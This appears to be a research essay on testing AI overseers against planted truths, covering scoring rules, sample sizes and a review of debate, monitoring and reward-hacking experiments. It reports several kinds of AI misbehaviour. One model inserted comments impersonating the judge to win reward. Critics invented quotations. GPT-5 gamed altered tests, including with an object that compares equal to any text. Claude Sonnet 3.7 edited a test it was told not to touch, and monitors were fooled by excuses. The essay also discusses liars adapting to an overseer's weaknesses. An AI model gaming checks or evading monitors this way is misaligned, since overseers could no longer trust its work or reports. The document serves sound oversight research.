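Prover-estimator debate needs particular care in a planted test because its theorem assumes that Bob can consult Alice's strategy, and so draw on whatever she knows. If the designer gives Alice the primes but doesn't let Bob consult copies of her, she can benefit from his errors even when her main claim is false. That failure would not contradict the theorem, because the test would not meet its assumption.

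If a judge is usually right about the 1,024-step arguments after one debate, either the puzzles leak the answer or the debaters argue differently when they are lying. As with a single AI, the designer can find out which by rerunning the test without telling the debaters whether the claim is true.

The designer can measure how much obfuscation helps a liar by running each false argument twice, once telling Bob which step is false and once not telling him. If the judge accepts the false claim far more often when Bob isn't told, the lie succeeds because Bob can't find the flaw. If the judge accepts it about equally often in both runs, a better protocol for finding flaws won't help, because the judge doesn't act on the flaw even when Bob can point to it.

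## Scoring the overseer

After a test, the designer can compare the overseer's verdicts with a record of which claims were true. The simplest score is the share of verdicts that were right, which depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. If 90 of 100 claims are true, an overseer can be right 90% of the time by accepting every claim without looking at the evidence, but it catches no lies. If it instead rejects every claim without looking, it catches every lie but is right only 10% of the time.

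Psychologists who study how well people spot lies face the same difficulty. People tend to believe what they hear, and Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) point out in *Deceptively simple* that this tendency looks like skill when most of the statements are true.

### Catching lies without rejecting everything

The detection rate is the share of false claims the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims it rejects. The difference between them is zero for an overseer that ignores the evidence, whether it rejects everything, accepts everything or flips a coin. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a review of more than 200 studies, which found that untrained people recognise 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Their false-alarm rate is 39%, so the difference is only 8 percentage points.

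If the overseer never abstains, this difference equals the gap in acceptance rates, a₁ − a₀, so it is also at most ε when the AI gives no evidence for its claims. When half the claims are true, accuracy is one-half plus half of this difference. Rejecting everything therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing, and people's 8-point difference gives 54%. With any other mix, the designer can use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of true claims accepted. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses it to compare lie detectors.

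The designer should still report both rates, because the two errors do different harm. If a developer trains an AI on the verdicts, accepting a wrong answer teaches the AI that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

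An overseer that cannot check a claim should abstain, but it has no reason to if the designer counts only right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make things up because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They later proposed stating a threshold t in the question. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.75, an overseer that cannot check a claim scores 0.75 by abstaining and an average of 0.5 by guessing, assuming its guesses are right half the time. An overseer that can check the claim scores 1.

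AI overseers may not follow such a rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Four larger, leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but all four would have scored higher at 0.75 and 0.9 by always abstaining.

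A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt. To find out, the designer can mix in claims that the overseer can check and so should not abstain on. The designer can also ask for a probability and apply the threshold t afterwards, which guarantees that abstentions never fall as t rises. The probabilities may need correcting first, and in Moon's study a correction fitted to one set of questions did not always work on another.

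### The cost of misplaced confidence

The logarithmic score gives the overseer a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it reported for the truth. An overseer that thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true minimises its expected loss by reporting 70%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

Suppose an AI makes confident claims with no evidence and half of them are false. An overseer that stays at 50% loses −ln 0.5 = 0.69 on every question. An overseer that moves to 90% after every claim loses −ln 0.9 = 0.11 when the claim is true and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 when it is false, an average of 1.20. The excess of 0.51 measures how much the AI's confidence alone misled the second overseer, since the claims came with no evidence.

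For an overseer that moves to probability p after every claim, the excess is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The excess is 0.02 at 60% and 1.61 at 99%, so it is negligible for a slight lean and large for near-certainty. An overseer that always reports 90% must be right more than 73% of the time to beat one that always reports 50%. The excess would detect the pattern described in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which a single AI adviser tended to make human judges more confident whether or not it was right.

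A report of 100% on a false claim gives an infinite loss. The designer can limit reports to between 1% and 99%, or use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the reported probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Under the Brier score, the overseer that stays at 50% loses 0.25 per question, and the one that moves to 90% loses 0.41.

These comparisons assume that the overseer starts by giving each claim a 50% chance of being true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) stresses that experimenters need to know what judges believed before a debate, since their accuracy afterwards may only reflect what they already knew. An overseer knows nothing about a fresh planted instance, but it may have a view about how often AIs lie. The designer should therefore ask the overseer for a probability before and after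 the AI's message, and explain that a separate coin flip decides whether each claim is true.

In Wright and colleagues' experiment, exactly half of each speaker's statements were lies. The researchers chose not to draw attention to this, to stop participants from adapting their answers to it, but a participant could still have kept count. Deciding each case by a separate coin flip avoids this problem, because counting earlier cases then doesn't help predict later ones.

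### Measuring whether honesty pays

If a developer rewards an AI for persuading the overseer, the overseer's mistakes also affect what the AI learns. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this effect with the agent score difference:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability the overseer gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability it gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. In their example these are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate rounds in which the overseer hears different arguments. A positive score means the AI does better by telling the truth, and zero means it gains nothing from honesty.

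The table compares five overseers on an even mix of true and false claims. Each accepts a claim when its probability is above 50%, rejects it when the probability is below 50%, and abstains at exactly 50%.

| Overseer | Probability given to a true claim | Probability given to a false claim | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | Average log loss | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays undecided | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
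| Believes every claim | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Doubts every claim | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Example from Sudhir and colleagues | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Checks the evidence | 90% | 10% | 100 points | 0.11 | 2.20 |

The agent score difference is the same for an overseer that stays undecided and one that believes everything, although the second is far more dangerous. Log loss distinguishes them. Scoring only the verdicts would also hide truth's small advantage in the example from Sudhir and colleagues, because that overseer accepts both true and false claims.

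### What judge accuracy rewards

Sudhir and colleagues proposed the measure because they objected to how researchers were testing debate. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), for example, compared the two by how often the judge was right.

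Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would make the judge more than 90% accurate without any oversight. Its agent score difference is zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily. Recchia and colleagues similarly call for checking whether an oversight method beats deferring to the AI.

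Many experiments avoid this problem by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, because a judge can be expected to do better when it always hears both sides than when it hears, half the time, only the wrong one. They also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy, although it is equivalent to their own measure for debates in which identical debaters speak simultaneously.

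This last objection depends on using logarithms. Suppose instead that the AI scores 1 when the judge sides with it and 0 otherwise. Its average score for arguing the truth, minus its average score for arguing a falsehood, is then twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. This holds for both debate and consultancy when sides are assigned evenly, so accuracy and the score difference rank the two in the same order. The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a planted test in which a coin flip assigns the sides, but it does apply to one in which the AI chooses its own side. Researchers still rely on judge accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a new protocol with debate.

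Sudhir and colleagues also ran a small demonstration on 100 grade-school maths problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and three stronger models argued for the answers, two of them with a calculator in some runs. The researchers scored the results with a Brier version of their measure, which as printed reduces to 2(p_true − p_false) and so cannot exceed 2.

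The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading a single one-sided argument. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, so by that formula the judge's belief in the consultant's answer was only 14 to 18 percentage points higher when the answer was true than when it was false.

Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt that made convincing the judge their only goal, which may explain part of the drop. The judge could also solve many of the problems itself. An unaided judge would score about zero on a planted puzzle, so any higher score would have to come from the exchange with the AI.

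### Laying out the rounds

The agent score difference requires two rounds on the same instance, one in which the AI argues for the truth and one in which it argues for a falsehood. A different person or a fresh copy of the AI overseer should judge each round, because an overseer that saw both would know that one claim was false. Using the same instance for both rounds also keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of honesty.

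If the designer used only planted instances, the honest AI would always say "planted" and the dishonest one would always say "null". An overseer that always chose "planted" would then get every round right. The test therefore also needs null instances, each argued both ways. Squares modulo N suit this design because an honest AI can support either claim. In families where it can support only one, the designer should report results for the two claims separately.

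Each version also needs its own control round with a bluffing AI, so that the designer of a lie-detection test can subtract the overseer's response to bluffs. For example, if an overseer flags 60% of lies, 15% of honest claims and 55% of the bluffer's false claims, only 5 points of the 45-point gap between lies and honest claims can be due to the AI's knowledge of the truth. As another control, Cooney and colleagues ask about things the AI is not hiding. They ask a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender whether it knows the user's age, so that an honest denial looks much like a dishonest one.

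The overseer should not know which kind of round it is judging, and the designer has to remove incidental clues. For example, an AI that uses a secret may take longer to reply, so a program should deliver all messages after the same delay. The overseer should also not see any results until the end.

Whoever interprets the overseer's replies should not know the truth either. A fixed format for verdicts leaves less to interpret. In Moon's study, a program that matched set phrases agreed with carefully checked labels on 84% of a random sample of replies, while an AI grader agreed on 97%.

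### How many rounds are enough

If an overseer accepts none of n false claims, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of accepting them is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This formula comes from *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which applies it to side effects in small medical trials. For 300 false claims, the limit is 0.99%. An overseer that accepts 1% of false claims has slightly less than a 5% chance of accepting none of 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299 trials.

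With an even mix, the designer needs about 600 rounds to get 300 false claims. A single miss among those 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. To allow for one miss and still show a rate below 1%, the designer needs 473 false claims. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 false claims without a miss. The usual formula for error bars doesn't work when there are no misses, because it gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which still give a nonzero margin in that case.

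Catching every false claim means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known, because an overseer that rejects everything will catch them all. The useful measure is how much more often the overseer rejects false claims than true ones. With 300 of each, a test measures that difference only to within about 8 points either way when both rejection rates are near 50%, so the 8-point difference found in people would be barely detectable.

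The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent. If the AI uses only 30 arguments and rewords each one ten times, the 300 rounds may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones. The limit on the miss rate would then be about 9.5%.

### A liar that learns from the overseer

Even with independent rounds, the limit applies only to the lying strategy that the designer tested. Suppose there are a thousand ways to present a false claim, and the overseer always falls for one of them and never for the others. An AI that picks at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the overseer has a 74% chance of catching all 300 of its lies. If the AI is rewarded for each success, it needs about a thousand attempts on average to find the weakness. It can then use that weakness every time, which raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 100% even though the overseer hasn't changed.

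A more capable liar may also fool the overseer more often without learning anything about it. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An overseer's miss rate with one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate with the next.

An AI that recognises the test is even harder to deal with. Kaur points out that if a model infers that someone is testing it and then settles on a single strategy, every result depends on that one decision. For example, a model that tells three hundred clumsy lies might be doing so only because it chose to lie clumsily.

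The designer can reduce the problem by letting the lying AI adapt to the overseer before the scored rounds. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does something similar with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model learns to give clues that earn a high score from an overseer, while the experimenters can compute each clue's true score. In a planted test, the designer can train the AI on the overseer's verdicts until its success rate stops rising, then freeze it and test the overseer on 300 new false claims. The AI might find a different weakness in another training run, so the designer should repeat the process and report the worst result as well as the average. Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst case, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI escape control.

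Running more rounds cannot rule out that a strategy the AI never tried would fool the overseer, but a proof sometimes can. The interactive proof that a number is not a square holds against every strategy, so a test of it only has to show that the overseer carries out the challenges correctly and continues them when the AI tries to talk it into stopping.

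## Experiments that tested overseers against a known truth

Researchers have tested overseers on short stories, computer programs, images, mathematical proofs and a party game, each time with a record of the right answers. The experiments differ in what stopped the overseer from finding the answer itself, and in whether the AI being overseen knew that its claim was false. Both differences affect what a score means, because an overseer that does well on problems it could have solved alone may fail on ones it can't solve, and an overseer that catches honest mistakes may still miss lies.

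### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The simplest way to stop a judge from checking the answer is to hide the evidence. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about 5,000-word stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Two debaters read the story and argue for different answers. The judge can't read the story, but sees the question, the answers and any quotations the debaters choose to show. The experimenters then use an answer key to determine which debater was right.

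Early results were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains with AI debaters, and larger gains when they optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained a model in debates against copies of itself.

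Some of debate's benefit comes from finding the relevant passage. Elasky and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found in 2024 that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

A debater assigned the wrong answer could read the story, so it could have worked out that the answer was wrong. But the experiments don't show whether it did, so we can't tell if it was lying or arguing without knowing which answer was right.

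Researchers can withhold evidence more cleanly with images. In the original 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal a few pixels at a time to a weak image classifier. A 2026 follow-up divided each image into 36 squares and let the judge see four. In the one-sided version, an agent that saw the whole image said what was in it and chose all four squares. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four to make the judge doubt the agent's claim.

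The first judge was trained only on randomly chosen squares. With this judge, a single agent named the right class less often as it got better at choosing squares. On six sets of images, its accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower than that of an agent that showed random squares. When the agent had an opponent, accuracy stayed within about four points of that baseline. Most of debate's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on squares that agents had chosen. On handwritten digits, the single agent was then right 94.4% of the time, and no version of debate exceeded 94.1%.

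The opponent had helped mainly because the judge treated hand-picked evidence as if it were random. Before crediting debate with an improvement, an experimenter should therefore check how well the judge does when it accounts for how the AI selects evidence. The agents in this experiment calculated only what the judge would conclude, not which class was right, so their false claims were more like bluffs than lies.

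### People judging subjects they don't know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 human judges on ten developments in science and technology that most people have not followed. The judges knew little about these subjects, but the experiment hid nothing from them. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

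Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. These figures overstate debate's advantage because the debate group started below 50%. Judges would also have improved if they had lost confidence in a mistaken belief and then guessed, and that could account for more than half of the gain. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

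The study also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over, but the increase was far from statistically significant, so it is at most weak evidence for that.

AI judges were harder to help because they already knew most of the answers. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 46% to 65% but did not significantly improve the AI judges' accuracy.

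When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the correct judge had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, so several copies of one overseer may be a weaker safeguard than they seem.

Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew which side was true. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same view, so they required each debater to argue from a consistent general position. But they chose the model for its overall ability and did not establish what it knew about each question.

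### Weaker judges with all the evidence

Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem and relied on it being weaker than the AI it judged. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle about patterns in grids. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge then decided whether the proposer's answer was correct. Test cases showed whether the programs were correct, and a hidden solution showed whether the grid answers were.

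In the baseline, a proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The score gave equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges with a critic accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as without one.

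*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one success in which a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree with n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given total s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail, n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

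In one failure, the critic correctly said that a program went wrong when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge confidently dismissed the objection without looking for the rule in the program.

In the two pairings that did not improve, the judge typically did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Reviewers read the transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked anything itself. The judge gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of them without a critic, but in only 31% with one. The critics in these pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, so they could give it little help. With only five pairings, it is hard to know how much each problem matters.

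Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, which gave the judge a specific objection to check. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more than the later rounds. For one pairing, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14 points to about 7, partly because the original prompt had made the judge reject too many correct answers when it had no critic.

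As far as anyone could tell, these were honest mistakes, since the proposer gave its own best answer and the critic was free to agree. In the discussion below *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one reader objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial. They had avoided making models defend answers the models thought were false, because doing so would have weakened the one-sided baseline. This makes for a fairer comparison of ways to mark ordinary work, but it doesn't show how well the judge would do against an AI trying to fool it.

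Weak judges that struggle to use criticism may do better with another format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used a single pair of consultants. The method also seems risky if both consultants are trying to mislead the judge, because they could agree on the falsehood.

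### Training an AI to exploit the overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* used a simplified version of Codenames to measure how much a model can exploit an overseer's weaknesses. A program guessed words in order of their similarity to the model's one-word clue and stopped when it hit one of four forbidden words. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before stopping.

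The researchers built overseers with known flaws. One, which they called negligent, ignored two of the forbidden words when it estimated a clue's score. A model trained with this overseer received an average estimate of 4.22 but a true score of 2.78. A model trained with a flawless overseer received a true score of 3.29.

They then added a reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated highly but a flawless one would have marked down. The true score fell to 1.73, while the flawed overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Without the extra reward, the experiment would have greatly understated how much bad work this overseer could let through.

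Adding a critic that pointed out dangerous forbidden words raised the true score to 2.87, even with the adversarial reward, and the overseer judged correctly 91% of the time. But the critic could not help an overseer that misjudged how similar words were, which was right only 65% of the time, with a true score of 2.40. The code determined in advance which flaws a critic could make up for, so this part of the result shows how the protocols work rather than how often they would help a real overseer. The reward pushed the model towards bad clues whether or not it knew they were bad.

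Kenton and colleagues studied a more realistic case with much larger models. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. The weaker model could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, such as a remark that the judge was convinced. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

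The researchers then trained the same model to play the critic as well, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which was the more useful result. A developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training, and so could not rely on stopping when the model trained without the critic was most accurate.

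In early runs with no word limit, the critic also learned to write longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse its opponent of misreading the problem. Letting the opponent reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, even though the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

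In one variation, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give a wrong final answer. It complied at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because it could win more easily with right answers. That is good news for training, but a problem for anyone who wants to test an overseer against a persistent liar.

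In another variation, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tried to predict such effects without training. It generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then calculated what would happen if each side chose the messages that most swayed the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the critic choose its most effective critiques made no clear difference.

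A rebuttal round improved accuracy further on programs and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Elasky and colleagues, in contrast, found that later rounds hardly mattered, perhaps because Arcadia was selecting solutions for their effect on the judge. The main results come from only 28 problems, so a small benefit from better critiques could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Finding errors that experts have marked

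A judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, and a score based only on verdicts would count that as a success. To detect this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions in medicine, maths, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with them. Some errors were a model's own mistakes, while others were written by experts or introduced by a model at their prompting.

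On the medical questions, the best model identified the actual error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. The comparison puts the clinician at a disadvantage, because the questions were chosen to be difficult and several clinicians had contributed to the answer key. In the hardest task, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, compared with 26% for human experts. The low expert figure also suggests that people disagreed about what the error was.

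Overseers that could reject a bad solution could not always say what was wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. Another AI model judged whether each explanation matched the expert's, which adds some uncertainty to all these scores.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, studied mistakes that strong models make on their own. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve recent olympiad problems, most of which called for a proof. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it was unjustified or depended on an earlier mistake, and found 780 wrong steps.

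GPT-5 was the best of the 29 AI checkers tested, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Weaker checkers accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 56%, and its published scores imply that it accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 caught 62% of the wrong steps in its own solutions but only 25% of those in solutions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An overseer that seems adequate when checking a model as strong as itself may therefore miss most of a stronger model's errors.

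Checkers did better with more time to reason, but not when a majority vote was taken among as many as 16 quick attempts by the same model. The voting result fits the poor results from groups of similar judges. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current checkers perform. The tendency of weak checkers to accept too much is more likely to last, since a developer's trusted overseer may always be weaker than its newest model.

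Experiments in maths also show why it matters which claim the overseer judges. Elasky and colleagues tried debates about final answers and found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on newly published problems, so a critic could correctly attack a step without showing that the answer was wrong.

### Tasks that no one can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to a planted test because its designers created the truth themselves. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed a test to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The AI is told to follow the instructions and report any faulty test. If its program passes the altered test, the AI has almost certainly cheated.

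Each change to a test has to work as intended, just as a null instance must not contain the hidden structure by accident. For the larger software tasks, the designers ran the original correct program and an unchanged one against each altered test, and discarded the test if either program passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks in one set and 3.4% in another. They could not check the smaller tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

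GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger tasks when the designers had altered one expected result, and on 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. In one case, it created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so that two incompatible tests both passed. On one set of smaller tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain when it found a faulty test reduced cheating from 92% to 1%.

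The designers also used the records of these attempts to test AI overseers. Two Claude models, acting as monitors, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small tasks. On larger ones, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The monitors often missed cheating because the AI gave a plausible excuse. In one task, the AI was supposed to make a program prefer new setting names over outdated ones. After failing the altered test, the AI did the opposite and said this was for backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this.

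*ImpossibleBench* does not settle whether that excuse was a lie or a misunderstanding. Other records show more clearly what the AI knew. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked out that a test demanded something impossible, reversed the test despite an instruction not to touch it, and said so in its summary. It knowingly broke the rules but did not try to deceive anyone.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The designers ran the monitors on unaltered tasks, where any flag should have been a false alarm, but most of the flagged attempts they examined were real cheating.

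### The experiment that is still missing

The table shows what each experiment lacks compared with a full planted test.

| Experiment | What settled the truth | What kept the overseer from checking | Did the AI know its claim was false? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-passage debates | An answer key | It could not read the story | It could have worked this out | Proof that the AI knew; a judge with all the evidence |
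| The 2026 image experiment | Image labels | It saw 4 of 36 squares | No; it predicted only the judge's belief | An AI that knows the truth; a judge with all the evidence |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Researchers' research into each topic | People did not know the subject | Probably, but not shown | Proof that the AI knew; questions nobody can look up |
| Elasky and colleagues | Test cases and hidden solutions | The judge was weaker | No; it gave its own best answer | A lying AI; problems the judge cannot solve |
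| *Incentivized Reward Hacking* | An exact calculation | The researchers built in flaws | Not shown | A real overseer; proof that the AI knew |
| Kenton and colleagues | An answer key | The judge was weaker | Only in runs with instructions to be wrong, and not for long | A persistent liar; problems the judge cannot solve |
| *FindTheFlaws* | Experts | The problems were difficult | No AI defended the errors | A lying AI; errors that stay hidden from stronger models |
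| *Hard2Verify* | Mathematicians | The proofs were difficult | Not shown; the errors arose naturally | A lying AI; errors that stay hidden from stronger models |
| *ImpossibleBench* | The designers' own changes | The software was complex | Sometimes | Control over what the AI knows and claims; a flaw the overseer cannot find |

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published experiment that combines a cryptographically hard puzzle, an AI shown to hold the puzzle's secret, and an overseer whose performance is scored. The nearest theoretical work includes that of Chiesa and colleagues, who prove theorems about what an overseer could learn when the prover holds a secret that the overseer lacks.

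The missing experiment could use existing methods. The puzzle about squares modulo N dates from the 1980s, and experiments with models trained to keep secrets have shown how to confirm that a model can use its secret. No one has yet measured how often people or AI overseers accept a planted lie about a question they have no feasible way to answer alone.

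## Whether results on planted puzzles carry over to real work

Suppose someone runs the missing experiment and an overseer catches 95% of the lies about squares modulo N. A developer who wants to use that overseer still needs to know whether it would do as well at checking AI-written research or policy advice. Airports, medical journals and software engineers have long tested human inspectors or automatic checks with planted problems, and some of their results are relevant to this question.

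### Long searches and unclear concepts

The puzzle about squares is clearly stated, but it is hard because factoring N would take too long. Judging whether a policy will reduce unemployment is hard because people disagree about what to measure and the evidence is incomplete. Enough computing power would solve the puzzle but might barely help with the policy question, so an overseer's score on one may be a poor guide to performance on the other.

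The best reply is that in both questions the overseer faces a confident claim it cannot check. It has to notice that the AI has offered no real evidence, ask for some, and withhold approval if none arrives. An overseer that accepts a claim about a number because the argument reads well has no obvious reason to be stricter with a claim about unemployment. But this reply covers only part of the job, because an overseer can learn to demand a certificate for every puzzle and still not know what good evidence for a policy would look like.

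Testers can also plant errors of judgement in ordinary work, as the BMJ, a medical journal, did with its reviewers. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), by the journal's editor at the time, describes a study in which Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 responded. The median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

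For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the errors in the three papers, or about 30%. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors about how a study fitted into its wider context, which a reviewer finds by understanding the field rather than by a long search.

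Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Leaving information out of a report is a different fault from using a biased method, so this rate is not strictly comparable with the rate for planted errors. Still, the study gives no sign that the planted errors made reviewers look worse than they were.

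Training reviewers to correct this weakness had only a slight effect in the study by Schroter and colleagues, and in an earlier trial the benefit was no longer apparent after six months, according to ASAPbio. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

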